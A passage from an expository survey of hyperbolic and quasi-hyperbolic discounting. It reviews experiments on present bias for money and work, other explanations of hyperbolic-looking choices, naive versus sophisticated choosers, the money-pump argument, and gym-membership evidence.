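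It isn't clear that participants in experiments reason like this about borrowing and saving. Augenblick and colleagues cite a study in which Coller and Williams explained the argument to participants in full and told them the market interest rates. This changed the participants' choices only slightly. Augenblick and colleagues' own participants discounted money at somewhere between 40 and 140 per cent a year, well above what most people pay to borrow.

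Lists like Halevy's, where a person must take all of one payment or all of the other, also have the same problem as estimates of k. A person who seems impatient may instead be indifferent to extra money. *Measuring time preference* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods economists have developed to deal with this. One is Andreoni and Sprenger's convex time budget, which lets people divide a sum between two dates.

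For example, a participant is due $20 in three weeks, and each dollar they take today reduces the later payment by $1.25. They can take $20 later, $16 today, or a mixture such as $8 today and $10 later. The experimenter repeats the question, varying the $1.25 price, the earlier payment date and the delay between payments. The experimenter estimates how quickly extra money loses its appeal from how much the division changes with the price, and estimates δ from how much it changes with the delay. If the participant takes more at the earlier date when that date is today than when it is in the future, at the same price and delay, β is below 1.

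Augenblick and colleagues used this method for both money and work, with largely the same participants. They recruited 102 people in Berkeley for seven weeks and based their main analysis of work on 80 of them. The work was transcribing lines of blurry Greek letters and completing rows in the game Tetris, and each task took just under a minute. In week 1, participants divided up to 50 tasks of each kind between weeks 2 and 3, at five exchange rates between earlier and later tasks. In week 2, with the work about to begin, they divided the tasks again. A computer then picked one decision at random from both weeks' decisions, and the participant had to carry it out. Those who completed everything received $100 in week 7, so the timing of their work did not affect their pay.

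With money, the participants were almost consistent. β was 0.974 across all choices and 0.988 among those with a three-week delay, where it was not significantly different from 1. With work, they planned in week 1 to do an average of 26.6 tasks in week 2, but when the time came they chose only 24.1, about 9 per cent fewer. The estimate of β for work was 0.888. At an exchange rate of one to one, the estimates imply that someone who planned 25 tasks for each week would do about 21 or 22 when the first week came and leave 28 or 29 for the second. When Augenblick and colleagues included a second round of the experiment, the drop was around 6 per cent. *Working over Time* (2015), the journal version, reports the same contrast between money and work.

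People's present bias for money was almost uncorrelated with their present bias for work (correlation −0.05). This is some evidence against the idea that each person has a single β that applies to everything, though the individual estimates are rough because each person made so few choices. In their choices about work, 29 per cent of participants were biased towards the future.

Halevy suspects that the design may have produced the difference. Participants were in the laboratory when they made their first decisions about work and online when they made their later ones. Decisions made in week 1 also had a 10 per cent chance of counting, compared with 90 per cent for those made in week 2. He notes that when Augenblick and colleagues ran a further experiment without this difference in probabilities, participants reduced their work significantly only at high interest rates.

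Uncertainty could also hide present bias. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days before the workday and once when the work was imminent. He found far greater present bias when the decision was certain to take effect. In Augenblick and colleagues' experiment, any single decision made in week 2 had only a 9 per cent chance of taking effect. If Reddinger's result holds up, their estimate of 0.888 may understate how much people put off work in ordinary life, where choices aren't subject to a random draw.

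Changing tastes are as much of a problem here as with the snacks. Strack and Taubinsky take figures similar to those of Augenblick and colleagues, in which people plan to do half the work in the first week but on average do 45 per cent. They calculate β under various assumptions about how the difficulty of working varies and when people find out about it. If the difficulty varies independently from week to week and people learn about both weeks when the first one arrives, β is 0.82 or 0.67, depending on how quickly extra work becomes more unpleasant. Under other assumptions, the same figures give values from 0.15 to 8.17, where any value above 1 would mean that people put extra weight on the future.

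The calculation shows that the estimate depends on something the experiment didn't measure, although these extremes require strong assumptions and the calculation doesn't show that people's circumstances vary in the necessary way. Strack and Taubinsky suggest measuring preferences against something whose value to the person won't change in the meantime, such as money in the distant future. If someone wants more of that money for doing a task today than they wanted when the task was a week away, and they have learned nothing that makes the task harder, present bias is a much more natural explanation. Strack and Taubinsky consider these conditions plausible in some recent work, including an experiment by Augenblick and Rabin.

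People may also plan too much work because they expect it to be easier than it is. To distinguish this optimism from present bias, Matthew Gibson and his co-authors ran a real-effort experiment in which they gave people information about their own past choices. The results were consistent with optimism and ruled out present bias as the only cause of dynamic inconsistency.

### Pooling the estimates

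Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. They found that people are present-biased on average, but the estimates vary widely, mainly depending on whether the reward is money. They also found modest selective reporting, which means the published estimates somewhat exaggerate present bias. Correcting for it narrowed the difference between money and other rewards.

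*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Wang 2025) covers 86 studies and estimates β separately by type of reward. After correction for selective reporting, β for money is 0.938 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For other rewards it is 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857), with no sign of selective reporting. Leaving aside ordinary discounting, a person with a β of 0.938 would want about $107 later in place of $100 now, while a person with a β of 0.750 would want a later reward a third larger than the immediate one. Present bias for effort is stronger than for money but weaker than for rewards that people consume, which fits the β of 0.888 that Augenblick and colleagues found for effort.

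Wang's two intervals don't overlap, so the difference between money and other rewards looks better supported than it did in Imai and colleagues' analysis. The two analyses may be compatible, because Imai and colleagues considered only convex time budgets. That method suits divisible things such as hours of work better than snacks, so their analysis may have included few of the rewards for which present bias is strongest.

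The small bias for money might also come from the way experimenters pay people. To make early and late payments equally convenient, many deliver the "immediate" payment some time after the session. *How Soon is Now?* raises the possibility that this removes the temptation and makes people look more consistent than they are. Imai and colleagues found that the length of this delay affects the estimates. However, Augenblick and colleagues paid cash in the laboratory straight away and still found a β close to 1.

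Pooling results doesn't solve the problems with the original studies' designs, because an average can't show whether time invariance holds or whether people's tastes changed between choices.

### Predicting where a person will reverse

Many discount functions allow reversals, but the hyperbola makes a more specific prediction. Once researchers know someone's k, they should be able to calculate which pairs of rewards will make that person switch.

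Earlier attempts had mixed results. Glautier and colleagues describe a study by Pope and others in which smokers, who had higher values of k, needed longer delays before they preferred the larger reward. The equation predicts this for groups, but the study didn't check whether each person switched at the delay predicted from their own k. Kable and Glimcher compared choices with and without an extra 60-day delay on both rewards. Even when the hyperbolic model predicted a reversal, most participants didn't change their choice, and those who did were as likely to change in the wrong direction as in the right one.

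Neither study allowed for the magnitude effect, so Glautier and colleagues preregistered a test that did. They asked people to choose between hypothetical rewards of £820 and £1,000. In the first stage, participants answered 160 questions about immediate and delayed money. A computer used their answers to estimate a separate discount rate for each sum, then calculated a "preference reversal zone" for each participant.

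Suppose a person discounts both sums at 0.1 per month and is choosing between £820 in six months and £1,000 some time after that. If the gap is shorter than about 2.2 months, they will wait for the £1,000 even when the £820 is immediate. If it is longer than about 3.5 months, they will choose the £820 even six months in advance. Gaps between these limits form the reversal zone, where they should choose the £1,000 in advance but the £820 when it is immediate. The computer presented gaps aimed at the middle of each person's zone, as well as gaps on either side of it. It did the same with exponential curves, which have a reversal zone if the smaller sum has the higher discount rate.

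Of the 282 people who completed the first stage, 89 gave answers too irregular to use. The researchers excluded another 84 because the exponential model predicted no reversal at their rates. A computing error excluded two more, which left 107. On either side of the zone, these participants mostly chose as predicted. Inside the zone, where they should have switched, the vast majority chose the £820 both times. The hyperbolic zones produced no more reversals than the exponential ones.

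People may well have reversed at shorter gaps, as Glautier and colleagues suggest. The delays averaged 4.3 months in the first stage and 54.4 months in the second, so the computer was using answers about months to predict choices about years. The failure is less surprising for that reason, but it still counts against the equation, which assumes the same k at every delay. The choices were also hypothetical and all made in one sitting of about 15 minutes, so the experiment tested the shape of the discount curve and not whether anyone would break a plan.

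The comparison between exponential and hyperbolic curves was inconclusive. With the rates from the first stage, the exponential model predicted the later choices better for only 32 of the 107 participants. But when the researchers fitted both models to the choices from both stages, an exponential with a single rate did far better overall. Even so, it was the best model for only 36 individuals, while the hyperbola with a single rate was the best for 42. Presumably the hyperbola fitted a few people so badly that they determined the overall result.

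Static reversals are enough to support the claim that people discount short delays differently from long ones. Showing that people break their plans requires evidence from the same person at two times. Experiments with food and work provide some of this evidence, though changing tastes may explain part of what they find. Experiments with money provide much less. Neither static reversals nor observations of the same person at two times give good grounds for using Mazur's equation to predict when a particular person will give in.

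## Other explanations of hyperbolic-looking choices

Hyperbolic discounting attributes people's greater impatience over short delays to their preferences. But someone with exponential preferences could answer like a hyperbolic discounter if they found the values hard to work out, or if they weren't sure the rewards would still be available on the payment date. The explanation matters for whether people keep to their plans, because not everyone who answers this way would give up the 100 on day 10 and take the 60.

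### The difficulty of valuing a delay

Someone who discounts at 4 per cent a month can find today's value of $50 in two years by multiplying 50 by 0.96 twenty-four times, but hardly anyone does this. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, argue that people approximate instead, and that their estimates respond too weakly to the length of the delay. An earlier version of the paper, *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2023), suggests that this might happen because people start from the middle of the plausible range and adjust too little.

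Suppose someone starts at $25 and moves only four fifths of the way to the correct value.

| Delay | Correct value of $50 | Value the person gives | Implied loss of value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $48.00 | $43.40 | 82% |
| 12 months | $30.64 | $29.51 | 41% |
| 84 months | $1.62 | $6.30 | 26% |

The correct figure in the last column is 39 per cent in every row. The person looks far too impatient over a month and too patient over seven years, although their preferences are exponential.

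To see whether real people make such errors, Enke and colleagues gave 500 online participants two kinds of task. In the first, participants used a list like Halevy's to show what earlier sum they valued as much as a hypothetical later payment, usually of $40 to $52 and up to seven years away. The second, which the researchers call an atemporal mirror, involved no waiting. Participants valued an amount such as "$50 shrunk 12 times", where each shrinking removed 4 per cent, and those whose choices counted received the money at once. This task has a correct answer, and participants can only lose money by giving a different one.

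Participants undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times. The implied annual loss of value fell by 5.8 percentage points for each extra year of delay and by 5.1 points, or 89 per cent as much, for each extra twelve shrinkings. (The paper's text gives slightly different figures and a ratio of 86 per cent.) When the researchers fitted the beta-delta model to the mirror task, they recovered the correct δ of 0.96 but also a β of 0.85, which would have looked like present bias if the answers had been about delay.

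Errors in the mirror task don't prove that the same errors drive choices about delayed payments, because people can feel that two years is a long time without multiplying anything. But participants who gave low values in the mirror task also tended to give low values to delayed payments. The correlation was 0.34 after allowing for the type of problem, roughly what researchers have found when they asked the same people identical questions about delay several months apart. So the two tasks probably share some source of error, though most of the variation between people remains unexplained.

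Two further experiments measured people's doubts about their own answers. One used hypothetical money with 645 participants, and the other used real food-delivery vouchers with 500. Each voucher was valid for only a week, so that participants couldn't treat it like cash. After each list, participants stated, as a percentage, how certain they were that the later payment was worth what their choices implied. Enke and colleagues call the shortfall from 100 per cent "cognitive uncertainty". They also repeated two of the lists to see whether the answers changed.

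With hypothetical money, participants expressed some doubt about 75 per cent of their decisions and changed their answers to 60 per cent of the repeated lists. The implied annual loss of value was 4.5 times as high at one month as at seven years in the doubtful decisions, but only twice as high in the confident ones. Impatience declined only a tenth as fast in decisions that showed neither doubt nor inconsistency as in the rest. Enke and colleagues conclude that errors cause at least 90 per cent of the decline; in the 2023 version, they put the figure at 85 per cent.

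Both figures may be too high. Someone who would always wait for the larger payment finds these lists easy, answers them the same way twice and has no doubts. Such a person also has a constant discount rate of zero. Enke and colleagues note that people who choose at the extremes of a list look artificially consistent. Some people may therefore be confident because their preferences are simple, which would produce a correlation between doubt and hyperbolic choices even if doubt did not affect discounting.

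The researchers avoided this problem in an experiment that made the task harder. They showed 302 people either the amounts or the dates as arithmetic, so that $40 appeared as "(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12", and allowed them 25 seconds. Average cognitive uncertainty was 35.2 per cent, compared with 21.7 per cent in the ordinary version. Impatience also declined faster, by 8.8 points per year of delay instead of 6.9. The time limit may have caused part of the change, but neither it nor the arithmetic is likely to have changed the participants' preference for early money.

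### The part that errors don't explain

All of these results concern the shape of the discount curve. Static reversals depend instead on how people respond to a front-end delay, an equal extra wait for both rewards.

Enke and colleagues tested it with gaps of four or six months, which began either immediately or after an equally long wait. In the delay task, this front-end delay reduced the implied annual loss of value by 4.2 points. In the mirror task, shrinking both payments additional times increased the implied loss by 3.8 points. Among the 645 people who reported their uncertainty, the reduction was 3.1 points and was not clearly related to how uncertain they were. The reduction disappeared when the arithmetic was harder.

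So these errors bend the curve without producing static reversals, and they may even hide some. For money, little remains after removing them. The beta-delta model, fitted to the answers of those 645 people, gives a β of 0.76 and a monthly δ of 0.978. At these values, moving a six-month gap from today to six months from now should cut the implied annual loss of value from 56 per cent to 23 per cent. The actual cut was 3.1 points, less than a tenth of the predicted cut. A β calculated from the shape of the curve is therefore a poor guide to whether someone's preferences will reverse, and the same doubt applies to a k calculated from choices between immediate and delayed money.

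Experiments with work are less open to the objection that people respond too weakly to the length of the gap between two dates. Augenblick and colleagues' participants divided tasks between the same two weeks both times they were asked, so this can't explain why they put off more work the second time. Experiments with pigeons also differ, because pigeons learn delays by experiencing them, whereas people in these experiments read about them. *Complexity and Time* (2025), the published version of the paper, states its hypothesis about "measured discount rates over money". Enke and colleagues think that similar errors could affect choices about consumption, but say that testing this will require new kinds of experiment.

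Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu questioned whether participants understand mirror tasks. In an earlier experiment by Oprea, people valued a set of 100 boxes of money. In the lottery version, the experimenter opened one box at random and paid what was in it. In the mirror version, participants received the average amount in the boxes, so there was no risk, yet they made much the same errors. The critics argued that many participants mistook the mirrors for lotteries. Three quarters had made at least one mistake in the training questions, and among those who had made none, the median error in the mirrors was at or near zero.

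Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the mean error in this group is still clearly different from zero, and that the training questions were meant to correct misunderstandings, not to measure them. The two sides' results are compatible because a typical careful participant values the mirrors about correctly, while most of those who err do so in the same direction.

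A similar confusion could affect the delay experiment if participants treated "shrunk 12 times" as a wait of 12 months. But then extra shrinkings should have made them more patient, as a front-end delay did, and they had the opposite effect. The median is weaker evidence. In the mirror task, 61 per cent of participants had a β below 1, so the median participant erred in the expected direction, but random mistakes alone might put about half of participants below 1.

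### Splitting a delay into parts

In a 2001 article, Daniel Read asked whether time discounting is hyperbolic or subadditive. If it is subadditive, people discount a delay more in total when they consider it in parts than as a whole.

Suppose someone values $100 in five days at $80 today, and $100 in ten days at $66.67 today. Both values fit Mazur's equation with k = 0.05. The first five days reduce the reward's value by 20 per cent, and the next five seem to reduce the remaining value by only 16.7 per cent, so the person appears to become more patient as the delay grows.

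But the researcher hasn't asked about the second five days separately. If asked on day 0 what sum on day 5 would be as good as $100 on day 10, a hyperbolic discounter would say $83.33, but a subadditive discounter might say $80, the same as for the first five days. The subadditive discounter's impatience over five days doesn't depend on when those days begin. It only seemed to decline because the researcher compared a short delay with a long one.

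These answers don't fit any discount function of the kind described so far. If each delay has a single weight, the discounts for the two five-day intervals must multiply to the discount for the full ten days, but 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.64 and the ten-day discount is 0.667. The person is indifferent between $66.67 today and $100 on day 10, between $100 on day 10 and $80 on day 5, and between $80 on day 5 and $64 today. Together, these indifferences imply that $66.67 today is only as good as $64 today. This is close to the cyclic preferences that Manzini and Mariotti find much more disturbing than a static reversal.

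Economists can represent such a person if they stop assigning each reward a present value. Manzini and Mariotti describe a model by Ok and Masatlioglu in which the discount depends on both dates being compared. The person prefers x at date t to y at date s if u(x) is greater than η(s, t)·u(y), where u is utility and η is the relative discount between the two dates. The model allows subadditivity because the discount between days 0 and 10 need not equal the product of the discounts between days 0 and 5 and between days 5 and 10.

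In Enke and colleagues' experiments, subadditivity was larger than the front-end delay effect. Participants valued payments over a whole period of eight or twelve months and over each half of it. Among the 645 people with hypothetical money, the implied annual loss of value was 8.6 points lower for the whole period than for the halves combined, while the front-end effect was 3.1 points. Subadditivity also appeared in the mirror task, at 9.9 points, so it needn't have anything to do with time. Enke and colleagues attribute it entirely to errors and write that people without cognitive uncertainty don't show it. That holds for the vouchers, but with hypothetical money their estimate for fully confident people is a statistically significant 3.6 points.

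If the discount between two rewards depends only on the length of the gap between them, moving both dates by the same amount doesn't change which one a person prefers. The 60 and the 100 are always five days apart, so a purely subadditive discounter ranks them the same way on day 0, whether they are near or far, and still ranks them that way on day 10. Subadditivity can explain why a discount curve looks hyperbolic, but not the static reversals that Kirby and Herrnstein found.

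### A risk of unknown size

Suppose that some event could destroy both rewards, and that it is equally likely to strike at any moment. If the person knows the hazard rate λ, the rewards survive for t days with probability e^(−λt), and the risk alone produces exponential discounting. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 what happens if they don't know λ. Let their beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k. The chance of survival is then an average over all possible hazard rates:

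∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · (1/k)e^(−λ/k) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

This is Mazur's curve. With k = 0.2, the 60 and the 100 are worth 20 and 25 on day 0.

If both rewards are still there on day 10, the person has learned that high hazard rates are less likely. After τ days of survival, the mean of their beliefs falls to k/(1 + kτ), which is 0.067 on day 10. The 100 is then worth 100/(1 + 0.067 × 5) = 75, so they wait. In general, survival to day τ multiplies the value of every remaining reward by 1 + kτ, so the ranking never changes. The person would take the 60 only if they ignored this evidence and kept k at 0.2.

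Such a person violates stationarity and time invariance but is consistent over time, like 15 of Halevy's students. Only by asking them again on day 10 can we distinguish them from a hyperbolic discounter. Risk is unlikely to fully explain hyperbolic choices about money, since Enke and colleagues told participants in the delay task to assume that payment was certain and still found the hyperbolic pattern.

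### Similarity

In 2003, Ariel Rubinstein proposed that people often compare the amounts with each other and the dates with each other, rather than calculating a value for each option. If one pair looks similar and the other doesn't, they choose based on the pair that looks different.

On day 0, waits of 10 and 15 days may seem much the same, while rewards of 60 and 100 clearly differ, so the person chooses the 100. On day 10, the choice is between 60 now and 100 in five days. The delays now seem different too, so the person can no longer decide by similarity and has to use another rule. If that rule favours immediate rewards, they take the 60.

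A test can separate this from hyperbolic discounting by making the amounts similar too. Suppose someone would wait a year for $130 instead of taking $100 today. If utility is roughly proportional to money, they accept an average return of about 0.07 per cent a day, or 7 cents on $100. A hyperbolic discounter is more patient about the last day of the year than about an average day, so they should also prefer $100.10 in 365 days to $100 in 364. Someone who chooses by similarity may treat the two amounts as equal and the two dates as equal, and could choose either option.

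If people compare descriptions, the wording should also affect their choices. Enke and colleagues cite evidence that measured discounting changes when experimenters state the same delay in different units, such as weeks instead of months. A discount function that depends only on the length of the delay cannot explain this change. The change is weaker evidence for the similarity explanation in particular, because different units could also make the calculation easier or harder.

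### A limited view ahead

In *It will be worth it, in the end*, Newall and Peacey (2026) object to the assumption, in both exponential and hyperbolic discounting, that people already know what each future outcome will be worth to them. In their model, people have to imagine the future, working forwards from the present. They discount exponentially up to their attentional horizon and ignore everything beyond it.

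Limited foresight leads to three kinds of mistake. People take up an addictive habit because they foresee the pleasure but not the later harm. They put off an unpleasant task because they foresee the effort but not the benefit. And they take a smaller-sooner reward because they don't foresee the larger-later one.

Preferences reverse only if the horizon changes. Newall and Peacey assume that imagining the future uses up attention, starting from the first outcome that matters, and that the same length of time takes less attention to imagine when it is further away. For example, imagining all of next month takes more attention than imagining the same month a year later.

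Suppose that imagining the time from a days ahead to b days ahead takes ln((1 + b)/(1 + a)) units of attention, and that the person has one unit available. On day 0, imagining the time from the 60 on day 10 to the 100 on day 15 takes ln(16/11), or about 0.37 units. Both rewards are within the person's horizon, and with a δ of 0.95 they plan to wait. On day 10, the same five days take ln 6, or about 1.79 units, which is more than the person has. The 100 is now beyond the horizon, so they take the 60. The 100 passes beyond the horizon about 1.9 days before the 60 arrives.

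The two theories predict different choices when the later reward is larger. On day 10, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 would wait for any later reward above 120. Someone who can't foresee anything beyond the next two days would take the 60 even if the later reward were 1,000. This seems implausible when both rewards are shown on the same screen, so the limited-foresight model fits laboratory choices poorly. Newall and Peacey intend it for everyday situations where nobody lists the later consequences, such as a dieter looking at a dessert menu.

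Even there, ignoring everything beyond the horizon is a strong assumption. Newall and Peacey support it with Herbert Simon's suggestion that chess players might look only a limited number of moves ahead. But Simon's player also estimates how good their position is at the end of those moves. Similarly, a dieter could know in a general way that dessert will set them back without imagining the next six months.

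The paper is theoretical and offers no new data. It cites a study in which heroin addicts and matched controls completed a story about a man thinking of his future. The addicts' stories extended nine days into the future on average, compared with 4.7 years for the controls' stories. This fits the model, but addiction could itself shorten people's horizons. Newall and Peacey also cite a small literature on interventions that seem to work by getting people to think about the future. Those results don't clearly favour their model over hyperbolic discounting, since imagining a reward vividly might also make it more attractive or reduce k.

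### Predictions about reversals and commitment

Newall and Peacey recommend thinking further ahead instead of precommitting, because people who have bound themselves can't adapt if circumstances change. But in their model, someone who sees the 100 on day 0 and knows they will lose sight of it by day 10 still has a reason to commit by putting the 60 out of reach. Someone who only misjudges delays has no such reason, but could use help with the valuation. Enke and Graeber found in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient.

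The table assumes that each explanation operates alone.

| Explanation | Static reversals? | Dynamic reversals? | Reason to want commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic preference | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the person foresees the switch |
| Errors from complexity | No; they bend the curve | No systematic switch to the smaller reward | No; advice would help more |
| Subadditivity | No, if only the gap matters | No | No |
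| Unknown hazard, with updating | Yes | No | No |
| Similarity | Yes, depending on the fallback rule | Yes, if the person compares delays afresh | Yes, if the person foresees the switch |
| Attentional horizon | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the person foresees the switch; thinking ahead may also work |

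## Naive and sophisticated choosers

Someone who will switch to the 60 on day 10 has a reason to commit on day 0 only if they expect to switch. On day 0, two people with a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1 both prefer the 100, but on day 10 they both prefer the 60. If on day 0 one expects to wait for the 100 and the other expects to take the 60, economists call the first naive, or a naif, and the second sophisticated. The two have the same preferences and differ only in what they believe about their own future choices.

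Many people are probably somewhere between naive and sophisticated. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) therefore describes a chooser by two numbers: the true β, and β̂, the value the person believes β will have in every future period. A sophisticate's β̂ equals β, a naif's is 1, and a partially naive chooser's lies between β and 1. Partially naive choosers know they will be tempted but underestimate how much.

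Someone with a true β of 0.5 and a β̂ of 0.8 expects the 100 to be worth 80 to them on day 10, so they expect to wait. It will actually be worth 50, so they will take the 60. With a β̂ of 0.55, they would expect the 100 to be worth 55 and correctly predict that they will take the 60. Partially naive people can therefore predict many of their own choices correctly. The person with a β̂ of 0.8 expects to wait for any later reward above 75 but will actually wait only for one above 120, so they mispredict their choice only when the later reward is between those amounts.

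### The report and the cinema coupon

Foresight matters when a person can keep putting off a decision, because the value of waiting then depends on what they will do next. It makes no difference to a single choice between acting now and acting on one fixed later date. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) illustrates the effect of foresight with a cinema that shows a mediocre film this Saturday (worth 3), a good one next Saturday (5), a great one the week after (8) and the best one in the fourth week (13). The naif and the sophisticate both have a β of ½, the time-consistent person has a β of 1, and none of them can commit in advance.

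In one version, the person has to write a report on one of the four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The benefit of the report comes later and is the same whenever they write it, so only the missed film matters. In the other version, the person has a coupon for one film and can't afford to see any others.

| Chooser | Writes the report in | Film missed | Uses the coupon in | Film seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
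| Time-consistent | Week 1 | 3 | Week 4 | 13 |
| Sophisticate | Week 2 | 5 | Week 1 | 3 |
| Naif | Week 4 | 13 | Week 3 | 8 |

In week 1, the naif deciding when to write the report compares missing a film worth 3 today with missing one worth 5 next week. Next week's loss counts for only half, or 2.5, so they go to the cinema and intend to write the report in week 2. In week 2 they compare 5 with half of 8, and in week 3 they compare 8 with half of 13. They put the report off both times and miss the best film.

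The sophisticate works backwards. They know that in week 3 they would put the report off, because missing that week's film, worth 8, would seem worse than later missing the film worth 13, which would count as only 6.5. Waiting in week 2 would therefore mean missing the film worth 13. That loss counts as 6.5, which is more than the 5 they lose by missing the week 2 film, so they will write the report in week 2. Knowing this, they can safely see the mediocre film in week 1.

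With the coupon, the naif skips the films worth 3 and 5 because the best film, at half its value, still counts as 6.5. But in week 3 they can see a film worth 8 immediately, so they use the coupon then. The sophisticate foresees this. In week 2, waiting would lead to the film worth 8, which counts as only 4, so they would see the film worth 5. In week 1, waiting would lead only to that film, which counts as 2.5, so they use the coupon on the mediocre film, worth 3. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this to a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times, where both players expect to defect in the last round and therefore have no reason to cooperate in the earlier ones.

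In both versions, foresight makes waiting less attractive, because sophisticates don't count on behaving well later. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, for any one-off activity of this kind, a sophisticate never acts later than a naif with the same preferences. Acting earlier helps people who are tempted to put something off, but hurts those who are tempted to enjoy something too soon.

Calling one outcome better than another is awkward when a person's preferences differ from week to week, so O'Donoghue and Rabin judge outcomes from an imaginary earlier period in which all four weeks count equally. The sophisticate's loss with the coupon doesn't depend on that standard, though. In week 1 they would rather have the naif's outcome, since 8 discounted by half is still more than 3, but they can't make themselves wait for it. They would commit to either of the last two films if they could. They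 have no use for commitment with the report, because they write it in week 2, which is what they most want in week 1.

A slight present bias can cause large losses. Suppose β is 0.9 and someone must do a task within 52 weeks, at a cost that starts at 1 and rises by 10 per cent a week. Next week's cost always counts as 0.99 of this week's, so a naif keeps waiting until week 52, when the cost is about 129. A sophisticate does the task in week 2, at a cost of 1.1, because they know that if they put it off then, they will do so for at least two weeks. If a reward grows in the same way, the sophisticate takes it in week 1, when it is worth 1, while the naif waits until week 51, when it is worth about 117.

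Neither type always does better with pleasures. For example, a person might have to choose one of three rewards: 3 this week, 12 next week with a cost of 15 afterwards, or 7 in the third week. A naif with a β of ½ passes up the 3, planning to wait for the 7, but takes the 12 the following week. A sophisticate foresees this and takes the 3.

Sophisticates can also act too early on unpleasant tasks. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone has a weekend to write a paper. It will be worth 12 if they write it on Friday night and 18 if they write it on Saturday or Sunday, but they will miss televised sport worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday or 13 on Sunday. A time-consistent person writes it on Saturday, for a net gain of 10. A sophisticate with a β of ½ knows that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday, when the net gain is only 5. They therefore write it on Friday, and an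 observer would see no sign of present bias.

### A little naivety and a longer menu

In the report example, a person with a β̂ of 0.6 behaves like the sophisticate and a person with a β̂ of 0.7 behaves like the naif. In week 2, the first person predicts that in week 3 the best film will count as 7.8, less than the 8 they would lose by writing the report then. They expect to delay again, so they write the report in week 2. The second person predicts that the best film will count as 9.1, so they trust themselves to write the report in week 3 and go to the cinema in week 2. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that a person with any degree of naivety, however small, procrastinates severely in some situations.

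O'Donoghue and Rabin also show that an extra option can keep someone from ever acting when they would otherwise have acted at once. Suppose a naif with a β of ½ can do a small job that costs 10 today and brings a benefit of 12 on every later day. A day's delay loses one benefit, which counts as 6, and halves the weight of the cost, which saves 5, so they do the job today. Now suppose they can choose between this job and a bigger one, which costs 100 and brings 30 a day. They plan to do the bigger job because it is better in the long run. But a day's delay now loses only 15 and saves 50, so they keep putting it off, and they never go back to the small job because they always expect to do the big one tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that an employee might join a pension plan immediately if it had one investment option, but put off joining if they had to choose among several.

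### The money pump

Naivety also leaves people open to exploitation. In philosophy, a money pump is a series of trades that takes money from someone and returns them to where they started. Some philosophers treat being open to one as a sign of irrationality. Here is a money-pump argument for a naif who will receive the 60 on day 10. Fees are in the same units as the rewards.

1. On day 0, the person prefers the 100 on day 15 to the 60 on day 10 by more than 2.
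2. On day 10, the person prefers the 60 immediately to the 100 on day 15 by more than 5.
3. Anyone who prefers one reward to another by more than a fee will pay that fee to swap them.
4. A trader offers to swap the 60 for the 100 on day 0 for a fee of 2, and to swap them back on day 10 for a fee of 5.
5. The person therefore pays 7 to get back the reward they started with, and ends with 53 instead of 60.
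6. A rational person would not pay to end up where they could have stayed for nothing.

The conclusion is that the preferences in the first two premises are irrational. A naif with a β of 0.5 and a naive hyperbolic discounter with a k of 0.2 each hold these preferences strongly enough to pay both fees. The loss is also real, because on either day the person would rather have the 60 without the fees.

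A sophisticate has the same preferences, but premise 3 is false for them. On day 0 they realise that if they buy the 100 they will sell it back and end up with the 60 minus 7, so they refuse and keep the 60. They compare the outcomes of accepting and refusing, not just the two rewards named in the offer. A partially naive person with a β of 0.5 accepts if their β̂ is above 0.55, because they expect the 100 to be worth more to them on day 10 than the 55 they would have after paying to swap back.

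The naif and the sophisticate differ only in their beliefs, so the money pump seems to expose a mistaken prediction rather than a defect in the preferences. A defender of the argument might answer that the sophisticate also loses out. They end with 60, although on day 0, when the rewards are worth 30 and 50 to them, they would have paid up to 20 for a swap they couldn't undo. But they lose out because they have no way to bind themselves, and perfectly rational people can do badly for the same reason, as the players in a prisoner's dilemma do.

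Time-consistent people sometimes end up with 53 too, for example if they pay 2 for the later reward, get an unexpected bill on day 10 and pay 5 to swap back. Nobody would call this irrational, because buying the later reward was sensible given what they knew. The naif's case is worse only because the naif could have predicted the switch. If naifs fell for the same pair of offers every month, we would naturally criticize them for not learning from experience.

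A deeper disagreement is about whether the person on day 0 is responsible for what the person on day 10 does. If one party on a town council pays to begin a road and its successor pays to cancel it, the town has lost money, but neither party was necessarily irrational. Premise 6 assumes that one person's choices over time should fit together in a way that two parties' choices needn't. Many people will find that plausible, but someone who thinks preferences may reasonably change as rewards come closer has been given no independent reason to accept it.

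It is also unclear how much the trader contributes to the argument. Without a trader, the naif loses no fees. Defenders can reply that the trader only reveals an existing conflict, but that conflict is just that the person ranks the rewards differently on day 0 and day 10, which everyone accepted at the outset.

The pump works equally well on a naive exponential discounter whose δ falls far enough between day 0 and day 10, so it isn't specific to hyperbolic discounters. It fails on anyone who attaches fixed weights to calendar dates, and on people who carry out their day-0 plan simply because they adopted it (resolute choice). The argument gives a naif a good reason to improve their predictions, but it doesn't prove that the preferences themselves are irrational.

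### Predictions about gyms and unpleasant work

Health clubs often sell contracts that save money only for people who exercise often. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) examined the records of 7,752 members of three clubs in New England. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid more than $17 a visit when they could have paid $10 a visit with a ten-visit pass. On average, they could have saved about $600 over their membership.

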